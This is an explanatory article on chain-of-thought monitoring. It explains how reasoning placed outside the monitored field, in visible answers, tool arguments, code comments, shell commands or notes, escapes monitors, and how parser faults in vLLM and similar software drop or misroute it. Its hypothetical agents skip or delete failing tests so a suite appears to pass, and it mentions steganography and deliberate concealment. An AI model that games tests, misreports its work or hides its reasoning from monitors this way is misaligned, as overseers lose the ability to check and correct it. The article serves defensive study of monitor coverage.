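# How monitors miss an AI model's reasoning when it is written in an unexpected place or format

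## What a reasoning monitor reads and how it finds the reasoning

A reasoning monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads an AI model's chain of thought and flags signs of misbehavior. The chain of thought is the text in which the model works through a problem before or between its answers and actions. At first, users got this text by asking for it, and found that a language model solved harder problems when they told it to think out loud. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write it at length without being asked.

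The models that most need watching are agents, which are models that software runs in a loop and connects to tools. The model writes a command or a search, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor and show it the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. A developer may also combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer,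 an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, gives two reasons to read a model's chain of thought. The first is necessity. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens (word pieces) the model has already produced. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through written text, which serves as the model's working memory. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. For example, models exploiting a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors with access to such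 text outperform action-only monitors, which see tool calls and final answers but no native reasoning.

All of this assumes that the text reaches the monitor. A monitor reads the text that other software passes to it, and that software finds the reasoning by searching for a marker.

### One turn, from raw output to verdict

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone can download and run, includes an example turn short enough to follow in full. The prompt sets the reasoning effort to low, declares a weather-lookup tool, and ends with a user asking about the weather in San Francisco.

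The model then produces its raw output, the full sequence of tokens before any software has split or removed anything. It begins with a marker that opens a channel named "analysis", followed by one sentence of reasoning to the effect that a weather function is needed. A marker closes that message. Another opens a message on a channel named "commentary", addressed to the weather function, with the city's name inside as structured data. A last marker tells the software to run the call. (The printed example has a slip of its own: the prompt declares a tool named get_current_weather and the model calls get_weather.)

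Next, software called the reasoning parser splits the raw output into reasoning, tool calls and the visible answer, which is the text a model addresses to the user. Here it would classify the analysis sentence as reasoning and the city's name as a tool argument, which is text a model passes to a tool. There is no visible answer yet.

The card's example ends at the tool call. In a monitored system, the parsed pieces would then go to the monitor, which would either approve the call or flag it. If the monitor flags the call, the system can block the response, substitute a safer action, or send the case for closer review, according to Korbak and colleagues. If the call goes ahead, the tool's result returns to the model and the loop starts again.

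Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing program, and the agent reasons that the repair is hard and that deleting the failing test would look like success. If the agent writes this in the analysis channel, the monitor receives it along with the command that deletes the test. If the agent writes it in a message to the user or in a comment inside the command, a monitor that reads only the analysis channel receives an empty field. The field would also be empty if the agent had not reasoned at all, so the monitor's input doesn't show that any reasoning is missing.

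### Four ways to mark reasoning

The oldest of the conventions still in wide use is a line prefix. In 2022 Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and tool use. The prompt contained worked examples, and the model imitated their layout:

```
Thought: I need the current weather in San Francisco.
Action: get_weather[San Francisco]
```

The software ran the action and added the result on a line that began with "Observation". A parser for this layout searches for certain words at the start of a line. The prefixes are ordinary text, so a model can depart from the convention by writing "Thinking:" or skipping the prefix without breaking any rule the software enforces.

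Many reasoning models use a pair of tags instead, an opening one before the reasoning and a closing one after it. In words rather than in the actual symbols:

```
(opening think tag) The tool returned 14 degrees, so I can answer. (closing think tag)
It is 14 degrees in San Francisco.
```

OpenAI's Harmony format, the one in the weather example, puts every message on a named channel. The channel indicates who should see the message: analysis is for chain of thought, commentary for function calls, and final for answers to the user. Special tokens set the channel in the real format; labels stand in for them here:

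```
analysis channel: The tool returned 14 degrees, so I can answer.
final channel: It is 14 degrees in San Francisco.
```

A model can properly state a plan outside the analysis channel, since it may also write a preamble on the commentary channel that outlines for the user what it is about to do. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's report on the model's page at the hosting site Hugging Face, quotes OpenAI's guide as saying that the preamble, unlike the chain of thought, is for the user to see. The report also lists places where the model's published chat template, the script that lays out messages for it, departs from the guide. OpenAI also instructs developers to remove the reasoning of past turns from a continuing conversation, so a monitor that reads the conversation history afterwards will not find it there.

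In the fourth convention the monitor's builder never handles markers. The provider's interface has already parsed the output and returns it as blocks with a declared type, or as an object with named fields:

```
"reasoning": "The tool returned 14 degrees, so I can answer."
"content": "It is 14 degrees in San Francisco."
```

Reading the reasoning from a separate field is convenient, but it makes the monitor depend on someone else's parser. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of how further training changes the language a model reasons in, an instruction in the prompt was supposed to switch reasoning off. The content field came back empty, and the text was in the reasoning field. Software that read only the content field would have found no output.

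### Placement is a habit

Ronacher (2026) argues in *What Is Reasoning* that reasoning is the same kind of output as the final answer and comes from the same part of the model, although the markers can make it look separate. The markers are special tokens, but the text between them is ordinary model output. When the model produces the token for the analysis channel, a parser sends what follows into a separate stream. The model keeps its scratch work out of the final channel because it was trained to, and Ronacher calls the destination of reasoning a "learned convention".

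Ronacher describes how DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, turns thinking on by writing the opening tag into the response before the model begins, and off by writing the closing tag there instead. The model then continues as if its thinking had just started or just ended. Gpt-oss starts without such a tag, and its own output determines whether the analysis channel opens. Ronacher guesses that some commercial providers also write the opening tag in advance.

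Disabling a model's thinking does not necessarily stop it from writing out its reasoning. Ronacher reports that older models with thinking disabled have reasoned in the bash tool, which runs commands on a computer, by having it print their thoughts to /dev/null, a destination that discards whatever it receives. This is a practitioner's anecdote, without counts or model names, but it fits the argument from necessity, which applies to tokens in general. A Transformer can use a comment in a command as working memory just as it uses a thinking block. The architecture may force a model to write its reasoning somewhere in the output, but the model puts it where the parser looks only out of habit.

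Native reasoning is chain of thought that a model writes where it was trained to, such as in a thinking block or the analysis channel. Misplaced reasoning is readable reasoning that bears on a decision but appears outside the place the monitor reads. Whether reasoning is misplaced therefore depends on the monitor. A plan in the visible answer is misplaced if the monitor reads only the thinking block, but not if it reads everything.

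### Other ways for a monitor to miss the reasoning

Misplaced reasoning is easy to confuse with three failures that need different fixes. The quickest way to tell them apart is to read all the raw output.

If the reasoning is nowhere in the text the model wrote, the model did it in its internal activations, and a better parser cannot recover it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models do without any chain of thought. Models do better at this as the base model gets better at predicting text, and some architecture changes also help. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes the set of tasks that the model can complete without a chain of thought as "greatly expanded".

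The reasoning may instead be in a form the monitor cannot read. Encoded reasoning ranges from a private shorthand, which looks odd to any reader, to steganography, in which word choice or word order carries a hidden message in text that reads normally. Researchers test for steganography by paraphrasing the chain of thought. If the model does worse with the reworded version, it was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader could not see.

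Unfaithful reasoning appears where the monitor expects it and reads well, but misstates why the model made its decision. A model may choose an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it. Researchers usually test for this by adding a cue that is shown to change the model's answer, then checking whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

Misplaced reasoning can be mistaken for unfaithful or absent reasoning. If a model acknowledges a planted cue in a sentence that the parser drops, a test run on the parsed text will score the model as unfaithful. If the parser drops everything, the model will seem not to have reasoned. Anyone measuring unfaithfulness or absence therefore needs to know the capture rate, which is the share of a model's written, decision-relevant reasoning that reaches the monitor.

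### A missing link in the five-condition chain

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a chain of five conditions that this kind of monitoring depends on. They assign each failure they found in the research literature to the earliest condition it breaks. The last column below applies their scheme to a case they do not list, in which the reasoning is readable and honest but never reaches the monitor.

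| Condition | Failures that Davies and Bearman list | Does misplaced reasoning break it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning | Reasoning in internal states; architectures that move away from text | No. The text exists. |
| 2. It is in readable human language | Language drift; compression into model-convenient text | No. |
| 3. It reflects the actual computation | Rationalization after the fact; steganography; training that teaches a model to evade a monitor | No. |
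| 4. The monitor catches harmful behavior | Weak monitor; collusion with the monitored model; evasion of a specific monitor | Yes, even if the monitor is a good one. |
| 5. The chain of thought adds value over watching actions alone | A shrinking gap between the two; chain of thought too poor to help | Yes, wherever the missing text was what would have helped. |

Reasoning that never reaches the monitor would show up at condition 4, but the explanations Davies and Bearman give there concern how capable the monitor is, whether it colludes, and whether a smooth rationalization can fool it. They treat whether the monitor covers all relevant traffic as outside their scope, though they note that red-team exercises (staged attacks on a monitoring system) have found weaknesses in coverage. They also don't claim that their five conditions are exhaustive.

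The omission can lead developers to fix the wrong thing. They advise that when several indicators fail together, the earliest broken link shows where monitoring first went wrong. When reasoning is misplaced, that rule points to condition 4, so a developer who follows it may pay for a more capable monitor and give it the same empty field. A separate condition between the third and the fourth, that the reasoning reaches the monitor, would catch the problem. Its indicator would be the capture rate.

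monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, come closer. They make coverage a claim of its own, apart from the claim that monitors would detect a rogue deployment. But by coverage they mean that monitors run in every setting where a developer uses its models internally. A monitor could meet that standard and still skip the same part of every transcript.

### Fault, training pressure and intent

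Reasoning can end up outside the monitor's view for three reasons, and the transcript alone may not show which one applies.

A software fault can make a monitor miss reasoning even when the model has not changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that gpt-oss-20b correctly followed its own convention of writing its reasoning in Harmony channels, but a scoring program built for think tags misread the output without raising an error. This was a format shift, meaning a change in tags, field names or layout that the parser's author had not planned for.

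Training can change how and where a model writes its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewards for short, tidy or inoffensive reasoning could make the chain of thought a poorer record of how a model reaches its decisions. By the same logic, a penalty that applies only inside the thinking block might lead a model to put the penalized words elsewhere, even without planning to. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This finding doesn't show whether models use that control to evade monitoring.

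Intent means that the model puts its reasoning somewhere because it expects no monitor to read it there. Korbak and colleagues treat deliberate concealment as a risk from future models that are more aware of their situation. A suspicious location is not enough to show intent. Someone had switched off the place where Ronacher's older models normally think, which is a simpler explanation for why they sent their thoughts to /dev/null than an attempt to destroy evidence. It would be better evidence of intent if a model moved its reasoning when its beliefs about the monitor changed but the task and settings stayed the same.

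## Listing the places where a model's reasoning can appear

An agent passes its output to the surrounding software in three parts: the reasoning field, the text addressed to the user, and the arguments of tool calls. Reasoning appears in all three. The model usually writes code comments, shell commands and saved notes inside tool arguments, though they look like separate places in a log.

How much a monitor misses by skipping one of these places depends partly on whether the text there is deliberation that shapes the model's next step or only commentary on a decision the model has already made. It also depends on whether the native reasoning contains the same thoughts, a question researchers have studied much less.

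### Native reasoning

Anthropic's interface returns a model's native reasoning in thinking blocks, which come before the answer and, when the model uses tools, between calls. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists twelve models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Fable 5.2, on which reasoning between tool calls "always appears in thinking blocks". The list does not include Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Haiku 5.5. Taken literally, the statement would mean that the listed models never reason in code comments. No interface can guarantee that, because the model determines what a comment contains.

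An empty reasoning field is sometimes normal. Claude skips thinking on requests it judges simple. On models that let a developer force a tool call, the response to a forced call starts with the call itself and has no thinking block. The field can also contain text that isn't reasoning. Some newer Claude models write short progress updates for the person watching, and the interface returns these as thinking blocks. With summaries turned on, a program cannot tell an update from reasoning.

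### The visible answer

Hybrid reasoning models can run with thinking on or off, and turning it off should leave only a direct answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by running Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model from Alibaba, in both modes on competition mathematics problems (MATH500 and AIME24) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. They also counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which models tend to write when they reconsider a step.

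| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer | Reflection words, all answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 703 | 0 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.9% | 958 | 646 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 92.8% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| AIME24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |
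| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 775 | 0 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 47.9% | 1,365 | 616 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 59.1% | 7,451 | 66,152 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote longer answers than the older model on all three tests, and in some of them it reconsidered what it had already written. On one geometry problem, it left the thinking block empty, wrote "Wait — this is not correct" partway through the answer, and still finished with the wrong number. With thinking on, it got the problem right.

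Wang and colleagues then had another language model, gpt-oss-20b, judge answers from three sizes of Qwen3. It labeled 92–100% of the no-think answers as containing reasoning outside the empty block. However, the geometry problem opens with the request "Please reason step by step", and a model that follows it will write its steps in the answer whatever its mode. The label doesn't distinguish a worked solution that the user asked for from reasoning the model was still using to reach its answer. This matters less for a monitor, since in both cases the steps that led to the answer are outside the reasoning field. Searching for reflection words would miss much of this text. On AIME24, the judge found reasoning in 98% of Qwen3-8B's no-think answers, which contained 24 reflection words in total.

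A comparison of matched models gives cleaner evidence that the habit comes from learning to think. The same researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on thinking examples, one on direct answers, and one on a mixture. On MATH500 with thinking off, the mixed model averaged 2,971 tokens and wrote 64,622 reflection words in total, while the model trained on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and wrote none. The mixed model also scored higher, 77.4% against 53.1%. On AIME24 the effect nearly vanished, with 854 tokens against 583 and a single reflection word, so a test on one kind of problem is a poor guide to another.

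Some models have no thinking block, but their reasoning can still appear in the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Path-Lock Expert* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a non-thinking release, averages 9,932 tokens per answer on AIME24 and gets 63.3% right, compared with 68.0% for the hybrid Qwen3-4B with thinking on. A monitor that reads only the reasoning field would receive nothing from the non-thinking release, even when the answer contains pages of working. The same paper tries to separate thinking and non-thinking modes by giving each its own weights in part of the network. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this cut reflection words on AIME24 from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer, but the answers still averaged 4,101 tokens.

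To study token use, Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a thinking block already filled in with one sentence saying the thinking was finished. The model went straight to a step-by-step solution. On two theorem-proving tests it did as well as with thinking on, using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other tests it did worse on a single attempt but caught up when the researchers allowed many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

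On a 2023 mathematics competition with a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking block and 28.9% with it. A limit that low can cut off a thinking model before it has written any solution, so the result doesn't show that thinking is useless. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, removing the thinking block barely reduced the number of tokens the model wrote. This result is more interesting for monitoring because the model may have done much the same work in its answer, though a token count can't confirm that.

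Further training can strengthen the habit. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained three hybrid models on mathematics with thinking turned off. They measured how a model's internal activations differ, on average, between thinking on and thinking off. As training improved the models' scores with thinking off, their activations in that mode drifted toward those seen with thinking on, and their answers contained more reasoning markers. To test whether the drift caused the improvement, they subtracted it while the trained models were answering. Across nine trained versions that had improved, this removed 42–79% of the gain in accuracy and, on average, about 64% of the gain in reasoning markers.

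The subtraction made the models repeat themselves more, which could lower scores by itself. But training had pushed two other versions away from thinking and made them less accurate. Undoing that drift raised their scores, which damage to the models alone would not do. A developer who trains a no-think mode for higher scores may therefore be teaching the model to reason in its visible answer.

Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* documents a related fault in a commercial model, Claude Opus 5. With thinking disabled, the model occasionally writes thinking tags, or an entire tool call, into its visible text. A tool call written this way never runs. A system-prompt rule against thinking makes the tags more common. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends lowering the effort setting rather than turning thinking off.

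### Text between tool calls

Agents also write to the user while they work, and developers often want them to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends that the model state its first step in a short visible update before the first tool call. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 readily announces what it is about to do and narrates corrections to its earlier statements more than previous models did.

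Most of the text in progress updates is commentary, but some of it explains a decision. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model writes that it will edit a file because a program never refreshes an expired token. Seven Claude models return such updates in thinking blocks, where a monitor that reads the reasoning field could find them. Opus 5 is not one of the seven.

In 2026, a developer building a tool to audit Claude's responses reported on an online forum that Claude seemed to keep deliberating outside the thinking block. Anthropic attaches a signature to each thinking block. The signature contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and lets the interface verify that Claude produced it. The developer's log contained a signed thinking block with a plan for checking three items, followed by a text block with an empty signature field, in which Claude went through the same three items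 and announced the first check. The developer worried that any audit would miss this second block.

This is weak evidence from one user and a few traces. The text block mostly repeats the plan in the thinking block, and it reads like ordinary commentary for the user. The empty signature probably means nothing either. Text blocks in Anthropic's sample responses have no signature field, so the developer's wrapper may have added an empty one when it wrote the log.

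### Tool arguments

Some tools exist only to hold reasoning. Anthropic introduced a "think" tool to give Claude a place to reason during complex tasks. As Willison (2025) explains in *The "think" tool*, its only input is a thought, and the tool does nothing. Anthropic now recommends native thinking in most cases, but other developers still offer such tools. Docker's *Think Tool* describes a version for models without native reasoning, in which an agent can write its thoughts "without producing visible output to the user". Even when such a system works as intended, this reasoning appears in the tool call's input rather than in the reasoning field or the answer.

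Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that reasoning written in a tool argument worked almost as well as native reasoning. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% without reasoning, 85.0% with reasoning in the argument and 86.3% with native reasoning.

Text in a tool argument may be reasoning that the model would otherwise have written elsewhere. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compares the entries that coding agents made in a scratchpad tool with the reasoning they wrote in runs without one. The wording was often close, so the entries were mostly thoughts that the agents would have written anyway. But because the runs were separate, the comparison doesn't show that an agent with a scratchpad also writes these thoughts in its native reasoning. If it doesn't, a monitor that reads only the native reasoning will miss them.

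Ordinary tool calls often carry no explanation. *EPISTEME* (2026) proposes a coding agent whose software does not run a command until the model states what kind of action it is taking and why. Every call therefore includes a short rationale, although a model can misstate its reasons there as easily as anywhere else.

### Code comments and shell commands

Comments don't affect how a program runs, so a model can use them to reason. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents across programming languages, gives examples of models that solve a problem in comments before they write any code. Google's Gemma derived a solution this way over two turns, then translated it into a working program. Qwen wrote a 35-line Java solution with 3,439 lines of comments, far more than the code needed as documentation. These individual cases don't show how common the behavior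 is.

It is harder to establish whether comments affect the code that follows. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) tested this by placing comments from stronger models at the start of weaker models' answers. The comments helped only when their content was correct, so the weaker models were using that content. But because the comments came from other models, the experiment doesn't measure how much a model gains from its own comments.

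The forum developer's second trace was also a set of comments, six lines at the top of a Python script that Claude submitted. In them, Claude worked out how some data was encoded. One began "Actually, looking at the JSON" and another "Wait - looking at the verify function". These comments look more like deliberation than those in the first trace because Claude revises its view as it goes, which is rare in comments meant for a later reader.

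Claude was also ignoring an instruction about when to use the developer's script, and the developer suggested it might be hiding its thoughts about this. The comments don't support that interpretation, because they are about data formats and never mention the instruction, and the developer could read the code they were in. Human programmers leave similar comments in their drafts, and a model trained on their code could have picked up the habit.

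There is even less evidence of reasoning in shell commands, only Ronacher's anecdote about models printing their thoughts to /dev/null. A monitor that read the results of tool calls but not the commands would also miss those thoughts, because they appear only in the command.

### Notes and files

A model may reread a note and act on it. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) examines agents that maintain a file of standing instructions over many rounds of work. Without comments, the file grew 211.3% larger than it needed to be. When the agents could record the reasoning behind an instruction as a comment, the file was 1.4% larger than necessary after 51 rounds, and the instructions satisfied the same share of hidden constraints. Agents that wrote comments but never read them lost 53.6% of the benefit, so the recorded reasons were influencing later edits. Because the researchers had enabled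 the comments, the experiment doesn't show how often agents keep such notes without being asked.

An agent may record its reason for an action in notes well before it acts. For example, it might write down on Monday why it intends to skip a test, then read the note on Thursday and skip the test. Because the note is already in its input on Thursday, the model doesn't need to repeat the reason in its reasoning field. If it doesn't, a monitor that reads only that day's reasoning field will miss the explanation.

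Working files can also record how a model reached a decision, even when they contain no prose. In one case from the *Tokenmaxxing* study, the model GLM spent 11 turns using Python to check mathematical properties by brute force, then wrote a Rust solution that worked immediately. The Python scripts and their results are the best record of why GLM wrote the Rust program the way it did.

### What reaches a monitor of the reasoning field

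The last column assumes that the monitor receives the reasoning field and nothing else.

| Place | Evidence that reasoning occurs there | Does the monitor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning | Provider documentation | Yes, to the extent that the interface returns it |
| Visible answer | Controlled tests by Wang and colleagues (2025) and Liu and Honavar; indirect support from Ma and colleagues | No |
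| Text between tool calls | Provider documentation; one forum trace that is probably commentary | Only on models that return this text in thinking blocks |
| Tool arguments | Tools built to hold reasoning; the measurement by Luo and colleagues | No |
| Code comments | Individual cases in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*; one forum trace | No |
| Shell commands | An anecdote from Ronacher | No |
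| Notes and files | An experiment with comments enabled, in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* | No |

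## Splitting raw output without losing reasoning

Even when a model writes its reasoning in the usual place, the monitor receives it only if the reasoning parser recognizes it. For this step, many developers who run open models use vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Anyone can read its code to trace where the parser sends a piece of text.

### How a parser divides the text

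vLLM's base parser for tagged reasoning begins by searching the finished output for the opening tag. If it finds one, it deletes the tag and everything before it. It then searches for the closing tag. The text before that tag becomes the reasoning, and the text after it becomes the answer. If there is no closing tag, the parser returns all the remaining text as reasoning and leaves the answer empty.

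Chat software usually displays a reply while the model is still writing it, so parsers also need a streaming version. This version receives the text in chunks and has to label each one before the rest arrives, using a record of what it has already received. In vllm-mlx, a separate project from vLLM, *vllm_mlx.reasoning.think_parser* tracks whether the output is in the "pre_think", "thinking" or "content" phase. An opening tag starts the thinking phase and a closing tag starts the content phase. vLLM's base parser instead checks whether each tag is among the tokens it has received so far.

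A tag can also be split across two chunks, and a parser that searched each chunk separately would miss it. vLLM avoids this by requiring each tag to be a single token in the model's vocabulary, and it raises an error otherwise. vllm-mlx finds split tags by searching the accumulated text, but by the time the second half of a closing tag arrives, the parser has already sent out the first half as reasoning. If the chunk with the second half also contains the first words of the answer, those go into the reasoning field too. The field then contains some stray text, but the monitor still sees all the reasoning.

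Missing tags do more damage. The table shows what the two base parsers do with irregular output, in their finished-output and streaming versions.

| Raw output | vLLM, finished | vLLM, streamed | vllm-mlx, finished | vllm-mlx, streamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing tag only | Splits at the tag | All answer | Splits at the tag | Splits at the tag |
| No tags | All reasoning | All answer | All answer | All reasoning |
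| Opening tag only | All reasoning | All reasoning | All reasoning | All reasoning |
| Some text, then a normal thinking block and answer | Drops the early text | Puts the early text in the answer | Puts everything in the answer | Puts the early text in the reasoning |

When the output has no tags, each project gives opposite results with streaming on and off, so a developer who tests a monitor in one mode learns little about the other. Parsers for particular models can also override the base behavior. For example, vLLM's *deepseek r1 reasoning parser* has its own streaming method.

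The last row shows the worst outcome in the table, because the dropped text reaches neither the monitor nor the user. Dropping it is intentional, and NVIDIA's *core.tokenizers.text.parsers.deepseek_r1_reasoning_parser* documents the same rule for DeepSeek R1-style output, where the parser discards any text before the first opening tag.

A model may also close its thinking block and then open a second one. vLLM's base parser splits at the first closing tag, so the second block ends up in the answer. vllm-mlx keeps treating blocks as reasoning until ordinary text begins.

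### Starting in reasoning mode

Some chat templates put the opening tag at the end of the prompt, so it never appears in the output. The parser for these models has to treat the output as reasoning from the first token until it reaches a closing tag. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, the documentation for a system that serves models, lists 18 parsers and marks seven as working this way, including those for DeepSeek R1 and Mistral. Most of the others need to find an opening marker in the output. The marker for IBM's Granite models is an ordinary English phrase, "Here's my thought process:".

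Whether untagged text is reasoning or an answer therefore depends on the template. vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.reasoning.glm4_parser* treats untagged output from GLM-4 as a normal answer, because GLM-4's template doesn't open a thinking block in advance. Qwen3's template does, so the same output from Qwen3 would be unfinished reasoning.

A parser that starts in reasoning mode fails when thinking is off. The model answers directly and writes no closing tag, so the parser puts the whole answer in the reasoning field and the user gets an empty message. A parser can avoid this by checking whether the request turned thinking off. vLLM's *identity reasoning parser* module handles output with nothing to separate by returning all of it as the answer. But NVIDIA warns that Kimi K2.7 may still reason when a request turns thinking off. A parser that relied on the setting would then put that reasoning in the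 answer.

Both mistakes are harmful, but a missing answer is easier to notice because users complain. When reasoning is missing, the product still works normally for users, but the monitor has less to read.

Output with an opening tag and no closing tag usually means the model ran out of tokens. In the forum thread *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*, a user asked Qwen3.5-4B where the 2020 World Series was played, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The model went back and forth between stadiums until the text broke off after the word "Wait", leaving the answer field empty. It probably ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, though an automated reply on the forum blamed the parser. In another thread, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, a user describes Qwen3.5-9B using up its whole token budget the same way on pages dense with data.

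That user wanted to set a thinking budget. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* explains that when the reasoning reaches the budget, the software forces the model to write the closing tag. The user then gets an answer, but the model may not have finished thinking, and any reasoning it writes after the forced tag goes into the answer field.

### A skipped test with the opening tag missing

Suppose a coding agent can't repair a failing test and decides to skip it. The template put the opening tag in the prompt, so the raw output contains only the closing one:

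```
The date test still fails and I can't see why. I'll mark it as skipped so the suite passes. (closing think tag)
The test suite now passes.
```

The next table shows the results of applying three vLLM policies to this output. The strictest, which vLLM formerly used for GLM models, required both tags. If either was missing, it returned the whole text as the answer.

| Policy | Reasoning field | Answer field | What a monitor of the reasoning field reads |
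|---|---|---|---|
| Require both tags (former GLM parser) | Null | Both lines, with the closing tag between them | Nothing |
| Split at the closing tag (base parser, finished output) | "The date test still fails and I can't see why. I'll mark it as skipped so the suite passes." | "The test suite now passes." | The decision to skip the test |
| Treat text as the answer until an opening tag arrives (base parser, streamed) | Empty | Both lines, usually without the tag | Nothing |

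Two of the three policies show the user the agent's plan and hide it from the monitor. The strict parser at least leaves a stray tag in the answer as a clue. The streaming parser skips a tag that arrives in its own chunk, so the plan and the answer read as one message.

Counting reasoning tokens would not reveal the problem. vLLM's base class counts only tokens after an opening tag, so the count for this output is zero under every policy, including the one that splits the text correctly.

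### GLM-4.7 and the missing tag

The strict policy failed in practice in December 2025, soon after the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-4.7. In the proposed code change *Add glm47 reasoning parser for GLM-4.7 models*, QwertyJack (2026) traces the problem to the chat template. GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 wrote their own opening tag, but GLM-4.7's template puts the tag in the prompt, so the model's output starts inside a thinking block.

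The setup instructions in vLLM's *GLM 4.7* gave users no reason to expect trouble, since they introduce a new parser for tool calls but keep the GLM-4.5 parser for reasoning. On December 23, a user of vLLM's forum sent the model the message "Hello, how are you?" and posted the full response in *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?*. The answer field contained six numbered steps in which the model weighed possible greetings, followed by a closing tag and the greeting itself. The reasoning field was null, but the response finished normally, with no error. Someone reported the same symptom on the model's Hugging Face page under the title *Jinja模板是不是有问题* ("Is there something wrong with the Jinja template?").

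An automated reply on the forum called the fault a problem with the model or template, "not a vLLM bug per se". chaunceyjiang (2026), who contributed a fix in *Support GLM-4.5 / GLM-4.7 with enable_thinking*, blamed "an incorrect implementation of the GLM45 reasoning parser". The second account is more useful to anyone building a monitor, because GLM-4.7 was following its template. A parser that requires a tag the template has moved will fail even when the model works correctly.

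vLLM merged that fix on January 6, 2026, two weeks after the forum post. By the end of the month QwertyJack had concluded that the standard GLM parser handled every GLM-4 model, and withdrew the proposal for a separate one. The fault remains in version 0.13.0 for anyone who hasn't upgraded. A report from February, *Reasoning content is output in 'content' when serving with vLLM*, describes the same symptom in a pre-release of version 0.16.0. It concerns a third party's compressed copy of the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, so it may have a different cause. NVIDIA's documentation for Dynamo also pairs GLM-4.7 with a parser that, by its own description, needs the opening tag in the output. If the description is accurate, that pairing would reproduce the fault.

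### Renamed fields and stranded tool calls

A monitor can miss reasoning even when it has been parsed correctly. vLLM used to return reasoning in a field named `reasoning_content` and now returns it in one named `reasoning`. Its documentation has a notice for developers to switch to the new name. The sample code there reads the field in a way that gives an empty value if the field doesn't exist, so a monitor that uses this pattern with the old name gets an empty value for every response instead of an error. Dynamo still uses the old name, so a monitor that has to work with both needs to check both fields.

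Client libraries can lose the field as well. LangChain's *BaseChatOpenAI*, part of a popular library for building agents, extracts only the fields in OpenAI's official specification. It ignores fields that other providers add, and the documentation gives reasoning_content as an example. In *@langchain/openai for AzureChatOpenAI isn't returning reasoning content or tokens*, hesamzkr reports a similar loss with gpt-oss-120b on Microsoft's Azure. The raw response, which an option attaches, contained the reasoning, but LangChain's parsed message did not.

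Tools make these losses more likely. Abhinavexists (2025), who proposed a fix to LangChain, reports that the library dropped DeepSeek's reasoning whenever a developer gave the model tools. Earlier, chaunceyjiang's *Fix the issue where reasoning_content is None when Thinkng is enabled* repaired a related fault in vLLM that appeared when a request required the model to call a tool. Agents nearly always have tools, so a developer who checks the reasoning field only in a plain chat may miss both faults.

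The split between reasoning and answer also determines which tool calls run, because vLLM looks for them only in the answer field. jatseng-ai's *reasoning: fix tool-call routing bug in GLM-5.1-FP8 at long context* describes a model that began writing its calls inside the thinking block once the prompt passed about 8,000 tokens. vLLM left the calls in the reasoning field and reported that the model had finished, so the monitor would read about an action that never happened. The opposite error could be more serious, because the tool parser also searches any reasoning that lands in the answer field, and a call that the model drafted and then rejected might run.

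vllm-mlx deals with stranded calls by moving them from the reasoning to the answer and writing a warning in its log. This can take reasoning along with it. If a call has no closing marker, vllm-mlx moves everything from the start of the call to the end of the thinking block, including any later thoughts.

### Agents that mark their thoughts with a prefix

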